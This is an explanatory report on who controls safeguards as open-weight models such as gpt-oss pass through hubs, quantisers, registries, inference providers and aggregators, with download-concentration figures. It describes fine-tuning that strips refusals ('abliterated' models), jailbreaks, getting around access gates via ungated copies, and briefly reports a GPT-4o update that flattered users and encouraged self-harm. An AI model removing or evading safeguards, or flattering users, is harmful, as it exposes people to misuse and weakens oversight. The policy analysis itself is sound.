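# Who Controls Safety Measures in the Distribution of Open-Weight AI Models

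## How an open-weight model reaches its users, and who can change its safeguards on the way

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. A text model has billions of them, and a person who has the files, a suitable computer and a program to run them needs nothing more from the developer. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind ChatGPT on servers it controls, however, and customers send requests over the internet. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source, since many developers publish the weights but keep the training data and code to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua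 Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

The developer of a closed model decides which safeguards every user meets. A safeguard is anything meant to limit harmful use, from trained refusals to a warning on a download page. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model may pass through several others before it reaches a user: a website that hosts the files, someone who retrains the model, someone who compresses it, a program with a built-in catalogue, a company that runs the model on its servers, and a service that picks among such companies. Each can affect which safeguards the user ends up with, mostly without asking the developer.

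### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, of about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and documented it more fully than most developers do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes safety work at two stages. Before training, OpenAI filtered the training text for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. Later, it trained the model to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice, and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around those refusals. In the same stage, the model learned to rank instructions by source. A system message, which whoever runs the service can set, outranks the application developer's message, which outranks the user's. The effects of both stages are stored in the weights, so every exact copy of the model has them.

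A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that reads the main model's input or output. *Qwen3Guard*, a documentation page from mozilla.ai, describes a freely licensed filter that covers 119 languages. It rates the user's prompt, or the main model's answer if given both, as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Somebody still has to install the filter, connect it to the main model and decide whether to block "controversial" content. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia, makes a similar distinction. It treats refusals and safety fine-tuning as safeguards specific to foundation models, while moderation can happen anywhere from the training data to the output.

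Developers of closed models combine these layers because each one can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this approach defence-in-depth, with safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards. It reports that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time. Only the training safeguards are contained in a model's weights. OpenAI acknowledges this by titling its document a "model card" rather than a "system card", because other people would build the systems and "will also make and implement their own decisions" about safety. It adds that some of them will need extra safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's own products.

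### How copies come to differ

Fine-tuning means training a released model further on new data to change its behaviour. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own support tickets to get better answers about its products. Models learn to refuse requests through training, so further training can weaken or remove those refusals. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review evidence that this happens both when people fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards and when they fine-tune it for harmless purposes. They conclude that a person with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this onerous. Some people fine-tune or edit models specifically to remove safeguards and label the results "uncensored" or "abliterated".

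Teaching a model knowledge that was filtered out of its training data is harder than removing its refusals, at least where the developer filtered out a whole scientific field. But Casper and colleagues also cite a test in which a filtering method applied to gpt-oss proved ineffective, and another in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them once its prompt included a textbook with the answers. The second result matters for distribution because anyone who connects a model to a search engine gives it access to similar material.

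Quantising, the other common change, stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the 20.9 billion weights of gpt-oss-20b would fill about 42 gigabytes, and Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, says the model needs about 48 gigabytes of memory to run in that form. OpenAI instead stored 19.1 billion of the weights at 4.25 bits each. If the other 1.8 billion stay at 16 bits, the total is about 13.7 gigabytes, which matches the published file size. The model then runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary computers have.

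Because of the rounding, a quantised model no longer computes quite what the original did. OpenAI dealt with this by carrying out the later stages of gpt-oss's training with the low precision already in place, so the 4-bit version is the original. More often, a developer publishes a model at 16 bits and other people round it afterwards.

### The route from OpenAI to a user

An open-weight model can reach its users by different routes. One user of gpt-oss may get it in two steps and another in five, and the copies they use can have different safeguards.

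OpenAI had the most influence at the start, when it trained the model, wrote the model card (the description page published with a model) and chose the terms. It picked the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and attached a usage policy. Such terms depend on users choosing to follow them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade, as a sign that legal protection offers little practical security once the weights are public.

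A developer can also gate its model, which means requiring people to request access before they download it. On Hugging Face, the model's owner can accept or reject each request and revoke an approved user's access at any time, according to the company's *Hub documentation*. A reply in the user forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* says that Meta's employees decide on requests for Llama and that Hugging Face in principle stays out of it. A gate covers only one model page, so it doesn't restrict copies on other pages. In another thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user who had waited a long time for Meta's approval was advised to look for an ungated copy, such as one uploaded by Unsloth, a company that compresses and repackages models. Although forum replies are weak evidence of official policy, this one is good evidence that the workaround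 is common knowledge.

The next party is the hub, a site where people upload models for others to download. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy, and Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, call it the primary global platform for open-weight models. Hugging Face has broad formal powers, including removing content and suspending accounts, according to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause from the policy under the name "Unranking the Content", which presumably lets Hugging Face make a model harder to find without deleting it. Users can report a model, which opens a public discussion (Hugging Face, *Moderation*).

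Hugging Face also influences users in gentler ways. When someone tags a model as not for all audiences, the site shows visitors a pop-up, which they can click through or turn off permanently in their settings. Since 2026, visitors have also been able to filter models by the program they use and the hardware they own, such as a particular Apple chip. This filtering has a side effect on safeguards because it tends to send laptop owners to someone else's compressed copy of a model rather than the developer's original.

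Unsloth makes such copies. Its *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* offers the smaller OpenAI model in versions from 2 to 16 bits, in a file format that programs for home computers can read, and had about 195,000 downloads in one month of 2026. Nothing in the description suggests that Unsloth tried to alter the model's refusals. The description reproduces OpenAI's text, although OpenAI did not make these files. It also links to a free online notebook for fine-tuning the model, which according to OpenAI can be done on consumer hardware. Longpre and colleagues describe such firms and hobbyists as a new layer of intermediaries between the makers of base models (the original releases) and the people who use them.

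Many people never visit a hub and instead install a program such as Ollama, which runs models on their own computer. When the user types a short name, the program downloads the model from a built-in catalogue, or registry. Ollama decides what the name "gpt-oss:20b" delivers, and in this case it stayed close to OpenAI's release. Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss* (2025) announces a partnership with OpenAI and says that Ollama keeps the original 4-bit format without further conversion and benchmarked its version against OpenAI's reference version for quality. Ollama also offers an optional web search.

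Whoever packages a model for Ollama can set a system message, a licence text and a chat template, which wraps each message in markers showing who is speaking. Because gpt-oss ranks the system message above anything the user types, a packager who writes one can shift the model's behaviour without changing its weights. This ranking depends on the template, because the model can distinguish a system message from a user's message only if the markers are correct.

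Hugging Face runs a service that lets Ollama users download tens of thousands of compressed models from its hub with one command. The service automatically selects a particular 4-bit version if the uploader has provided one, and otherwise "one reasonable quant type". It also selects a chat template from a list of common ones. An uploader can add a system prompt by putting a small file next to the weights. One of the four models Hugging Face suggests trying is an "abliterated" Llama 3.1, a version with its trained refusals removed.

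The automatic choices can go wrong by accident. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user traced their local models' odd behaviour to this bridge. The website showed a long, complex template for a compressed copy of Google's Gemma 4, but the copy on the user's machine had a template of only a few lines. The user complained of odd behaviour in general and gave no evidence that refusals were affected.

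People without the hardware or patience to run a model themselves can rent access from an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers. Of all the parties in the chain, the provider has the control most like that of a closed model's developer. It sees the prompts and can keep logs, put a filter in front of the model, or stop serving the model at any time. Whether it uses those powers is a commercial choice. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes one arrangement. The French developer, which also hosts models, offers filters with adjustable thresholds. The customer turns them on by adding a field to a request, and so decides whether they apply to any given user.

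The last business in the chain is the aggregator, which offers models from many providers through one interface. When a customer of the aggregator OpenRouter requests a model without naming a provider, the service picks one. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* lists the criteria: the effective price, two measures of speed, how often the provider turns requests away for lack of capacity, how often requests fail, and whether the provider returns well-formed tool calls (the commands by which a model operates other software). The criteria do not include safeguards. OpenRouter sends most of the traffic to providers near the top of the ranking and chooses among them at random for each request, so two people sending the same prompt to the same model may reach hosts with different filters, and one of those hosts may have none.

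Customers can override this by naming or excluding providers, refusing those that store data, or asking for a given level of quantisation ("unknown" is one of the permitted values). The documented settings don't let them ask for a host that filters harmful requests.

### Control over availability and control over behaviour

These powers fall into two groups, which discussions of "who controls safety" often confuse. Some determine which models people can get, through removing, gating, ranking or declining to host them. Others determine how a model behaves once someone has it, through fine-tuning, quantising, templates, system messages and filters. The table shows which powers each party has, with those over availability on the left.

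| Party | Remove or refuse | Gate | Steer search or choice | Set the default version | Filter prompts and answers | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own page only | Its own page only | No | Makes the original | Only in services it runs | Model card |
| Hub | Any page on the site | Supplies the switch; authors use it | Yes | For some one-command downloads | Not on downloaded copies | Tags, pop-ups |
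| Fine-tuner or quantiser | Its own versions | Its own page, if it wants | No | Chooses precision, template, system prompt | Not on downloaded copies | Can copy, rewrite or omit the model card |
| Registry | Any catalogue entry | Possible; gpt-oss needs one command | Through its catalogue | Yes | Not on local copies; can set a system message | Description, licence text |
| Inference provider | Yes, for all its customers | Accounts and terms | Only in its own catalogue | Precision, template, system message | Yes | Yes |
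| Aggregator | Any model or host it lists | Accounts and terms | Yes, by routing | Picks the host | Depends mostly on the host | On its listings |

Hubs have a great deal of control over access to models but very little over how the models behave. Hugging Face can delete an uncensored model, but the deletion does not restore refusals in any existing copy, and the original model, which is still on the site, remains as easy to strip of its safeguards as before. Quantisers mainly control behaviour. Unsloth, for example, cannot stop anyone from getting gpt-oss, but its rounding and chat template affect how every copy downloaded from its page behaves. Inference providers control both access and behaviour, but only for their own customers.

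Hubs rely so heavily on controlling a model's availability because a hub that only distributes files cannot see how people use them. Gorwa and Veale point out that a model is both content and a tool. Some models contain material, such as memorised passages from the training data, that a hub can judge much as it would judge a picture or a text, although finding it can be hard. But one person may use a model as a tool for research and another may use the same model for harassment, and the hub can only make its decision about the file.

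### Why the developer cannot recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluation after the release found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Four months later it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model family. Casper and colleagues' argument that open release is irreversible rests mostly on the contrast between these two cases. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because every request ran through its own servers. By the time of their paper, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and nothing OpenAI does to its own page affects those copies.

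A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worth doing, but anyone who runs the model can easily disable the filter. No one can monitor use centrally, either. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and cut off offenders. A copy of gpt-oss on a laptop sends nothing back to OpenAI, so OpenAI might not learn that it had a reason to recall the model.

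Taking a model down from one site does not remove it from others. After the image-model hub Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that some of the deleted models had been uploaded again to Hugging Face, a larger site.

Developers can't recall weights once they are released, so safety work has to happen beforehand. To test what an attacker could do, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as the company could make it in biology, chemistry and cyber-attacks. Its internal safety group concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI also found that on most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model already came close to them. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer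 had reported such tests. They and *Beyond the Binary* also recommend releasing in stages, starting with a limited group, because a developer can still change its mind while it holds the weights.

An open-weight release is "irreversible" in the sense that copies will continue to exist, but the number of people who can use them may still fall. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ending service can make a model much less accessible. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, distinguishes models that are available from models that people can run in practice. Her example is the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters and is too expensive for many people to run. The larger version of gpt-oss needs a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few people own, so most of its users probably depend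 on hosts that could drop it. The smaller version runs on a good laptop, so no one can withdraw it from people who have their own copy.

OpenAI could publish a corrected version of gpt-oss at any time, but it would reach people only as fast as quantisers converted it, registries pointed the old name at the new file, hosts swapped it in, and owners of local copies downloaded it.

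## Arguments for and against leaving safety decisions to distributors

OpenAI cannot change the copies of gpt-oss that other people hold, so most later decisions about those copies fall to hubs, hosts and other distributors. Some writers want distributors to take on more of these decisions and to make them better. Others answer that removing a model achieves little because copies can spread elsewhere, that no private company should decide which lawful tools people may use, or that the important decision is the developer's earlier choice of whether to publish a very capable model at all. Defenders of open weights add that spreading control among many people is itself a protection. Much of this disagreement depends on how people get their models, so evidence about that can settle some of it.

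### Hubs as a point of regulation

Major laboratories, universities and hobbyists all publish on Hugging Face, so a rule it enforces reaches many models. For this reason, Gorwa and Veale, who study the regulation of online platforms, want model hubs to become a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point", though most of their article is about why this is difficult.

A moderator can judge a post by reading it, but has to run a model to judge it, and nobody can try every prompt. Some of a model's output is memorised text. GPT-J, an early open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale consider what they call semantic reconstruction even harder to deal with. This is when a model produces something that appears in no single training document, such as a person's biography assembled from facts scattered over several websites, or an imitation of someone's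 voice saying words they never spoke. A hub often can't see the training data, and even if it could, its staff might not foresee what the model would combine.

Because a model is also a tool, a hub must choose whether to judge it by what its maker intended, what people have done with it so far, or what they could do with it. Gorwa and Veale compare these with the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to check, since uploaders often state it in the title and model card, but an uploader who wants to hide it can describe a harmless purpose instead. A hub has to follow what happens elsewhere on the internet to learn about actual misuse, and it needs tests and people who can interpret them to judge capability. Mistakes may also do more harm than they do on social media, because a model can produce abusive images or messages for as long as someone keeps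 it running.

Hubs have mostly tried milder measures than deletion, such as switching off the demo on a model's page, requiring an account, making the model harder to find, or asking users to accept terms and leave contact details. Gorwa and Veale think these steps may limit casual misuse, but anyone who can still download the file can run it elsewhere. They suggest that collecting unverified contact details may be "friction theatre". Hubs also rely on licences that forbid particular uses, so staff must interpret terms that any uploader may have written. Hugging Face once cited a clause against political activities when it removed a model that generated songs in Xi Jinping's voice. It has also tried public debate over individual decisions on its discussion pages, but this takes too much time to work for more than a few models.

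To address these weaknesses, Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs could look for problem models themselves, by scanning model cards for keywords, building classifiers that flag models for review, and hiring staff to search for harmful ones. But hubs are small by the standards of the technology industry, and Gorwa and Veale don't think they should attempt all the analysis alone. Social media companies already use outside fact-checkers, researchers with access to data, and "trusted flaggers", organisations whose complaints they treat as more reliable. For models, Gorwa and Veale propose a standard "evidence pack" setting out what a complainant must supply to show that a model can cause a given harm or that someone has misused it. A pack for copyright complaints, for example, might specify how to test whether a model reproduces protected work.

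They also want hubs to enforce only licences from an approved list, with terms that someone could realistically apply. Since hubs will make mistakes, someone should fund appeals, replies to complaints and outside oversight. GitHub, the software-sharing site, set a small precedent. After removing and then restoring a popular video-downloading program, it set aside $1 million to help developers contest similar takedowns.

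All this would make a hub's decisions fairer and better informed. But the proposal is worth much less if removing a model doesn't reduce harm, and Gorwa and Veale's case studies of three sites can't show whether it does.

### Whether removal only moves the problem

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "cat-out-of-the-bag" for the argument that one company's precautions are futile if another company supplies the same thing without them. The second part of the argument is that if a distributor removes a model, people determined to misuse it will find another copy, while security researchers and artists making lawful adult images will lose convenient access.

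Meta at first limited its original LLaMA model to researchers, but people soon shared it over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from 23,947 image models advertised for uses that at least one of seven major hubs prohibits or restricts. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, CivArchive, an archive with no published content policy, received from Civitai nearly four-fifths of the harmful models it gained that month. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The original sites had banned about 12% of the harmful models that CivArchive listed.

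Wang and colleagues describe the burst as a migration, although it may partly reflect an archive copying in bulk. Their data also provide a good argument against the view that distributors' rules are futile. CivArchive mostly links to files on other sites, and about a quarter of the harmful models it lists have at least one download link to Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded the copies. Access to models outside one hub's rules therefore depends partly on another hub with its own rules. The supply of text models with their refusals removed also looks concentrated. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) attributes 45% of the repositories to ten actors.

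Kamachee and colleagues answer the futility argument with research on online piracy. In one study they cite, removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although anyone willing to look could still find it. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so a modest obstacle might stop a good share of them. The comparison is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead. The 11–14% figure measures that switch, so it can't show how many people would give up on making a deepfake if their usual site no longer provided the means.

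Civitai's ban on models of real people offers a rougher but more direct check. Kamachee and colleagues report that users re-uploaded over 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total. Users may have uploaded others to sites where nobody counted them, but most do not seem to have reappeared on Hugging Face, the largest hub.

The history of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models from Stability AI, is less encouraging. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 models tagged as sexual built on version 2, compared with 37,075 built on the unfiltered version 1, and they count this as a success for filtering. The filtering did work for version 2, but people who wanted sexual images could still use version 1, and they later built another 19,015 such models on SDXL, a newer model.

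Friction is therefore most useful against harms that grow with the number of casual users, such as deepfakes. It is poor protection against something one determined person could do, such as making a biological weapon, because that person will make the extra effort.

### Whether a company should decide

When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on posts from a notorious forum, an anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool". The complaint is about the hub's authority. Many models that break a hub's rules are lawful in many countries, yet the hub's staff decide whether people there can easily get them.

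Hubs also disagree about what to forbid. All seven policies that Wang and colleagues compared restrict deepfakes of real people, but only three restrict models for sexualised poses. That category covers 17,499 of the 23,947 models in the sample, though many of them also fall into other categories. Some rules are also very broad. In 2023, Hugging Face's rules covered anything that violated "any applicable law or regulation", which, according to Gorwa and Veale, seemed to include the law of every country.

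Contributors to open-source software projects such as Debian, a free operating system, govern themselves, but most open-weight models have no similar community to which a hub could hand safety decisions. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, looked for such communities around 1.1 million models on Hugging Face. Only 8.5% of the models had attracted even one comment or proposed change. Most fell out of use quickly, and few groups lasted long enough to develop rules. Developers usually release a model as a finished object, which gives people less to debate and improve together than software that changes line by line.

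A hub can reply that it needs some rule, and that declining to host a file is very different from banning it. This is a good answer for a small hub but a weaker one for a hub that most people use. The objections that removal is futile and that it gives hubs too much private power also conflict. If copies remain easy to get elsewhere, the hub doesn't control what people can use, and the objection about private power is much weaker. Both objections can hold only in a moderate form, in which removal inconveniences ordinary users, lawful and otherwise, while determined ones get around it.

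### The case for dispersed power

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic as favouring closed models at the frontier. The first three have business reasons for their position, as Nvidia sells the chips that run the models and Hugging Face distributes the models, but their argument still deserves an answer.

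*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from staff at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. It argues that if anyone can download a model, outside researchers can check the developer's claims, and regulators and civil society can run their own tests. Security teams can adapt the model for defence without depending on a few suppliers, and organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines. More people gain a say in how AI develops, and less depends on any single point of failure. A user who finds one distributor's safeguards too strict or too weak can go to another.

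Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, think this dispersal is well under way. They say a repackager's compressed copy of a model can affect what people use as much as a major original release. Kaffee leads Hugging Face's policy work in the EU.

But having many models to choose from doesn't guarantee many ways to get them. Longpre and colleagues describe the same ecosystem as decentralising and consolidating at once. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) shows the consolidation in llama.cpp, the free program that Ollama and other local software depend on. It examines 7,681 accepted code changes from March 2023 to March 2026. Independent contributors made about 65% of the changes in the early months but about 30% by 2026, as the share made by company employees and the core team grew.

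In February 2026 the founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face. The company now runs the largest model hub and employs the core maintainers of a program that many people use to run the hub's models at home. Formats and download tools connect the two. Lee and colleagues say Hugging Face is approaching what the sociologist Michel Callon called an "obligatory passage point", which everyone has to go through. Nvidia's planned purchase of the company would give a chipmaker control of that point. Counts of code changes don't measure power directly, however, and anyone may copy llama.cpp and continue it independently, but few people are likely to do so while the official version works well.

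Where control is in fact dispersed, flaws and abuse are harder to address. Tse and colleagues note that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to everything people build on it, and no one can correct every copy or watch them all for abuse. Defenders of open weights make a good case that many people should be able to inspect and adapt models, but that doesn't mean nobody should be able to act when something goes wrong.

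### Vetted access to the most capable models

Toh and Jain accept most of the case for openness but make an exception for frontier models. Under their proposal, small models for teaching would stay open to everyone. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks, with stricter requirements for more capable models, and some could still be open or gated downloads. Developers would not publish the weights of frontier models. Vetted organisations would use these models through a service that keeps records and can cut off access.

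Four scales would determine a model's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the dangers of the field it is used in, and its purpose together with its safety record. The strictest of the four results would decide, so a developer couldn't get a very capable model into the open tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, because developers would be judging their own models and legislators are slow and work with coarse thresholds.

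*Beyond the Binary* likewise makes openness depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues would set the danger thresholds lower for open releases than for closed ones, because no later safeguard can be relied on to limit the harm from a mistake. They do not propose keeping frontier models closed in general.

This approach has one large advantage over moderation by hubs: someone examines the model before release, when it can still be withheld. A serious weakness, as *Beyond the Binary* points out, is that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. Because open models are less than a year behind closed ones, vetting by only some developers delays the spread of dangerous capabilities by months, which may be valuable if defenders use the time well. A US Commerce Department agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify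 restricting open weights and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them. Models have become far more capable since, so that conclusion needs revisiting.

Vetting frontier models would also do nothing about most of the models that hubs struggle with today. Of the 23,947 harmful image models in Wang and colleagues' sample, 22,806 were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an existing model and that nobody would class as frontier AI. Hubs would still have to decide how to handle deepfakes, however strict the vetting.

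### When control works, and when it is accountable

A distributor's ability to reduce harm and others' ability to hold it to account depend on separate conditions. The conditions below are working tests drawn from the arguments above and have no official standing.

A distributor's decision can succeed if most of the relevant traffic passes through it, if it can detect the problem, and if the users it turns away don't simply switch to another source. These factors multiply. In a hypothetical case, a hub handles 80% of the downloads of some kind of harmful model. It finds and removes the models behind half of those downloads, and half of the affected users get the same thing elsewhere. Removal then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of all such downloads. A hub with 20% of the traffic and the same detection and switching rates would prevent 5%, and probably less, because its users have more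 obvious alternatives. Even a dominant hub can therefore achieve very little if it detects almost nothing.

A distributor is accountable if it publishes its rule, gives a reason for each decision, allows an appeal, and lets outsiders check its work. The table shows how to test each condition and what changes when one distributor dominates.

| Condition | How to test it | What changes when one distributor dominates |
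|---|---|---|
| Most traffic passes through it | Its share of downloads or requests | One decision reaches most users |
| It can detect the problem | The share of known problem models it finds | It can afford more staff and has more copies to compare |
| Users do not simply switch | Use on other sites after a removal | Leaving costs users more |
| Published rule | Whether users can predict decisions from it | A vague rule affects nearly everyone |
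| Stated reason | A record of each removal and who asked for it | Governments and owners need to press only one company |
| Appeal | Whether someone new reviews the decision and can reverse it | A wrongly removed model has no comparable home |
| Outside scrutiny | Access to records for researchers and regulators | Outsiders have few rivals to compare it with |

When distribution is concentrated in a few hubs, each hub has more control over which models people use, and any failure to hold it accountable does more harm. The hardest conflict is over how easily users can switch hubs. Removing a model works only if users don't go elsewhere to get it, but going elsewhere is also their usual remedy against a bad decision. A hub that is hard to leave can therefore enforce safety rules more effectively, but it can also do more harm if those rules are bad.

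A large hub can still explain its decisions and hear appeals, and it can better afford to do both than a small one. Smaller hubs might get some of the benefits of size without merging if they coordinate, as Wang and colleagues recommend. For instance, they could share lists of banned files, which would make it harder to move a deleted model from Civitai to Hugging Face. But a model listed by mistake would disappear from every participating site, and its maker would need to know who runs the list and how to challenge it.

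## Download records: how concentrated distribution is

Hugging Face's download records are the best evidence of each distributor's share of downloads. The site has many uploaders and none dominates, although a few that repackage other people's models have grown very large. But Hugging Face's own servers delivered every file in the records, so counting uploaders can't measure the company's power over all uploaders.

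### How Longpre and colleagues counted

Longpre and colleagues used weekly download counts from Hugging Face's internal databases, from June 2020, when the company began recording them, to August 2025. The site's public pages show only the last 30 days of downloads. The researchers excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads. These were under half of the 1.88 million models then on the site, but they accounted for 97.6% of the downloads.

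The download counts include at most one download per user per day. Without that rule, a test machine that fetches the same model every few minutes would look like hundreds of users.

Old models also distort download counts, because software often keeps loading a model long after people have stopped using it. For example, vLLM, a program for running models on servers, downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its automated tests. For most of their market shares, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. This rule also excludes real use of older models, and it measures age from the upload date, so an old model counts as new if someone uploads it again. That is presumably why Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out in 2022, ranks second among the models of August 2024 to August 2025.

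If a hobbyist compresses Meta's Llama and uploads the result, each download of that copy can be credited to the hobbyist or to Meta. Longpre and colleagues use both methods. Crediting Meta shows whose training put the refusals into the model, while crediting the hobbyist shows who last handled the file before the user.

### From three companies to thousands of uploaders

Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads, and those from the hundred largest developers accounted for over 90%. Most of these models turned text or images into numbers for search and classification rather than generating content, so refusals were rarely relevant.

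The release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 made downloads less concentrated. Image models of its type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year, and thousands of people trained small add-ons for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from a fifth to more than half. By 2025, companies' share had fallen to 37%, from about 70% before 2022, while unaffiliated users' share had risen from 17% to 39%.

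Concentration began to rise again in 2025, this time around Chinese firms. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for about 14% of the past year's downloads, and China's total share of 17.1% passed the American share of 15.8%. Longpre and colleagues see a cycle in which a new technology spreads downloads across many developers, and downloads later concentrate among those who lead the next technology. The evidence for a cycle is thin because it covers only one swing and the start of its reversal, but the 2025 rise continued in later counts.

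### The growth of repackagers

Among uploaders of new models in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the most downloads, with 16.4%. It converts other developers' models for LM Studio, a program for running models on a home computer. DeepSeek's own account came second with 9.6%. The comfy account, which does similar conversion work for the image program ComfyUI, had 5.4%, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple's chips, had 2.6%. Longpre and colleagues put the combined share of the three conversion accounts at over 22%, and the separate shares add up to 24.4%. Four of that year's ten most-downloaded models have a conversion format or the word "repackaged" in their names, including a 4-bit copy of the smallest Llama 3.2.

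Quantised models made up 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. These percentages come from 2,875 leading models that paid annotators classified by hand and that account for about half of all downloads. Growth in model size explains much of the demand for quantised models. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Most people's computers had not kept up with the largest models, and compression is the usual way to make such models run on them.

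The people who run LM Studio's account choose the format and precision of the files behind about one in six downloads of new models. Their purpose is to convert models, while some other uploaders deliberately remove refusals. Download counts can't show whether a conversion has accidentally weakened a model's refusals. Some models are also modified by several uploaders in turn, and in 7% of downloads the model had been through at least two rounds of modification.

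Repackagers appear to have become even more important by 2026. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from that summer that ranks Unsloth, the compression firm, as the third-largest source of derivative models on the site, after Qwen and Google.

The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 models in 2026, far more than anyone else, and tuned many of them to their own chips, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of the same summer report by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of the year were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones.

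The share of a developer's downloads that comes from copies on other accounts varies widely. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) traced language-model downloads in September 2026 back to the original developers. Copies on other accounts made up 70% of downloads for Mistral's models, 38% for Qwen's and 8% for OpenAI's. AI models run this news site, so its numbers warrant some caution, but its figure for Meta is roughly in line with another source. It gives Meta 40.8 million downloads a month, or about 245 million over six months. Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, from a Chinese state newspaper, cites Hugging Face for a six-month figure of 227 million.

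The likely explanation for OpenAI's 8% is that the company released gpt-oss already compressed to 4 bits, so most users didn't need anyone else's version. If so, a developer that wants people to run the copy it tested can do a lot to encourage that by publishing a compressed version itself. This is only one case, though, and gpt-oss differs from Mistral's models in many other ways.

### How concentrated the uploaders are

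Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, it runs from nearly 0, for a market of very many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A firm with 20% of the market adds 400 points, while ten firms that each have 2% add a total of 40.

In Longpre and colleagues' ranking for the year to August 2025, the ten largest uploaders had 16.4, 9.6, 5.4, 4.6, 3.6, 3.4, 3.1, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.2% of downloads. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by summing the squares of these shares. The largest uploader adds 269 points, the second adds 92 and the other eight add 102 combined, for a total of 463.

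Uploaders outside the top ten shared the remaining 46.6% of downloads. None of them can have had more than 2.2%, so together they add at most 2.2 × 46.6, or about 103 points, to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The HHI is therefore between 463 and 566, about the same as for a market of 18 to 22 equal uploaders. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated only above 1,800. Even if one company owned all three of the big repackaging accounts, the HHI would rise by only 290 points.

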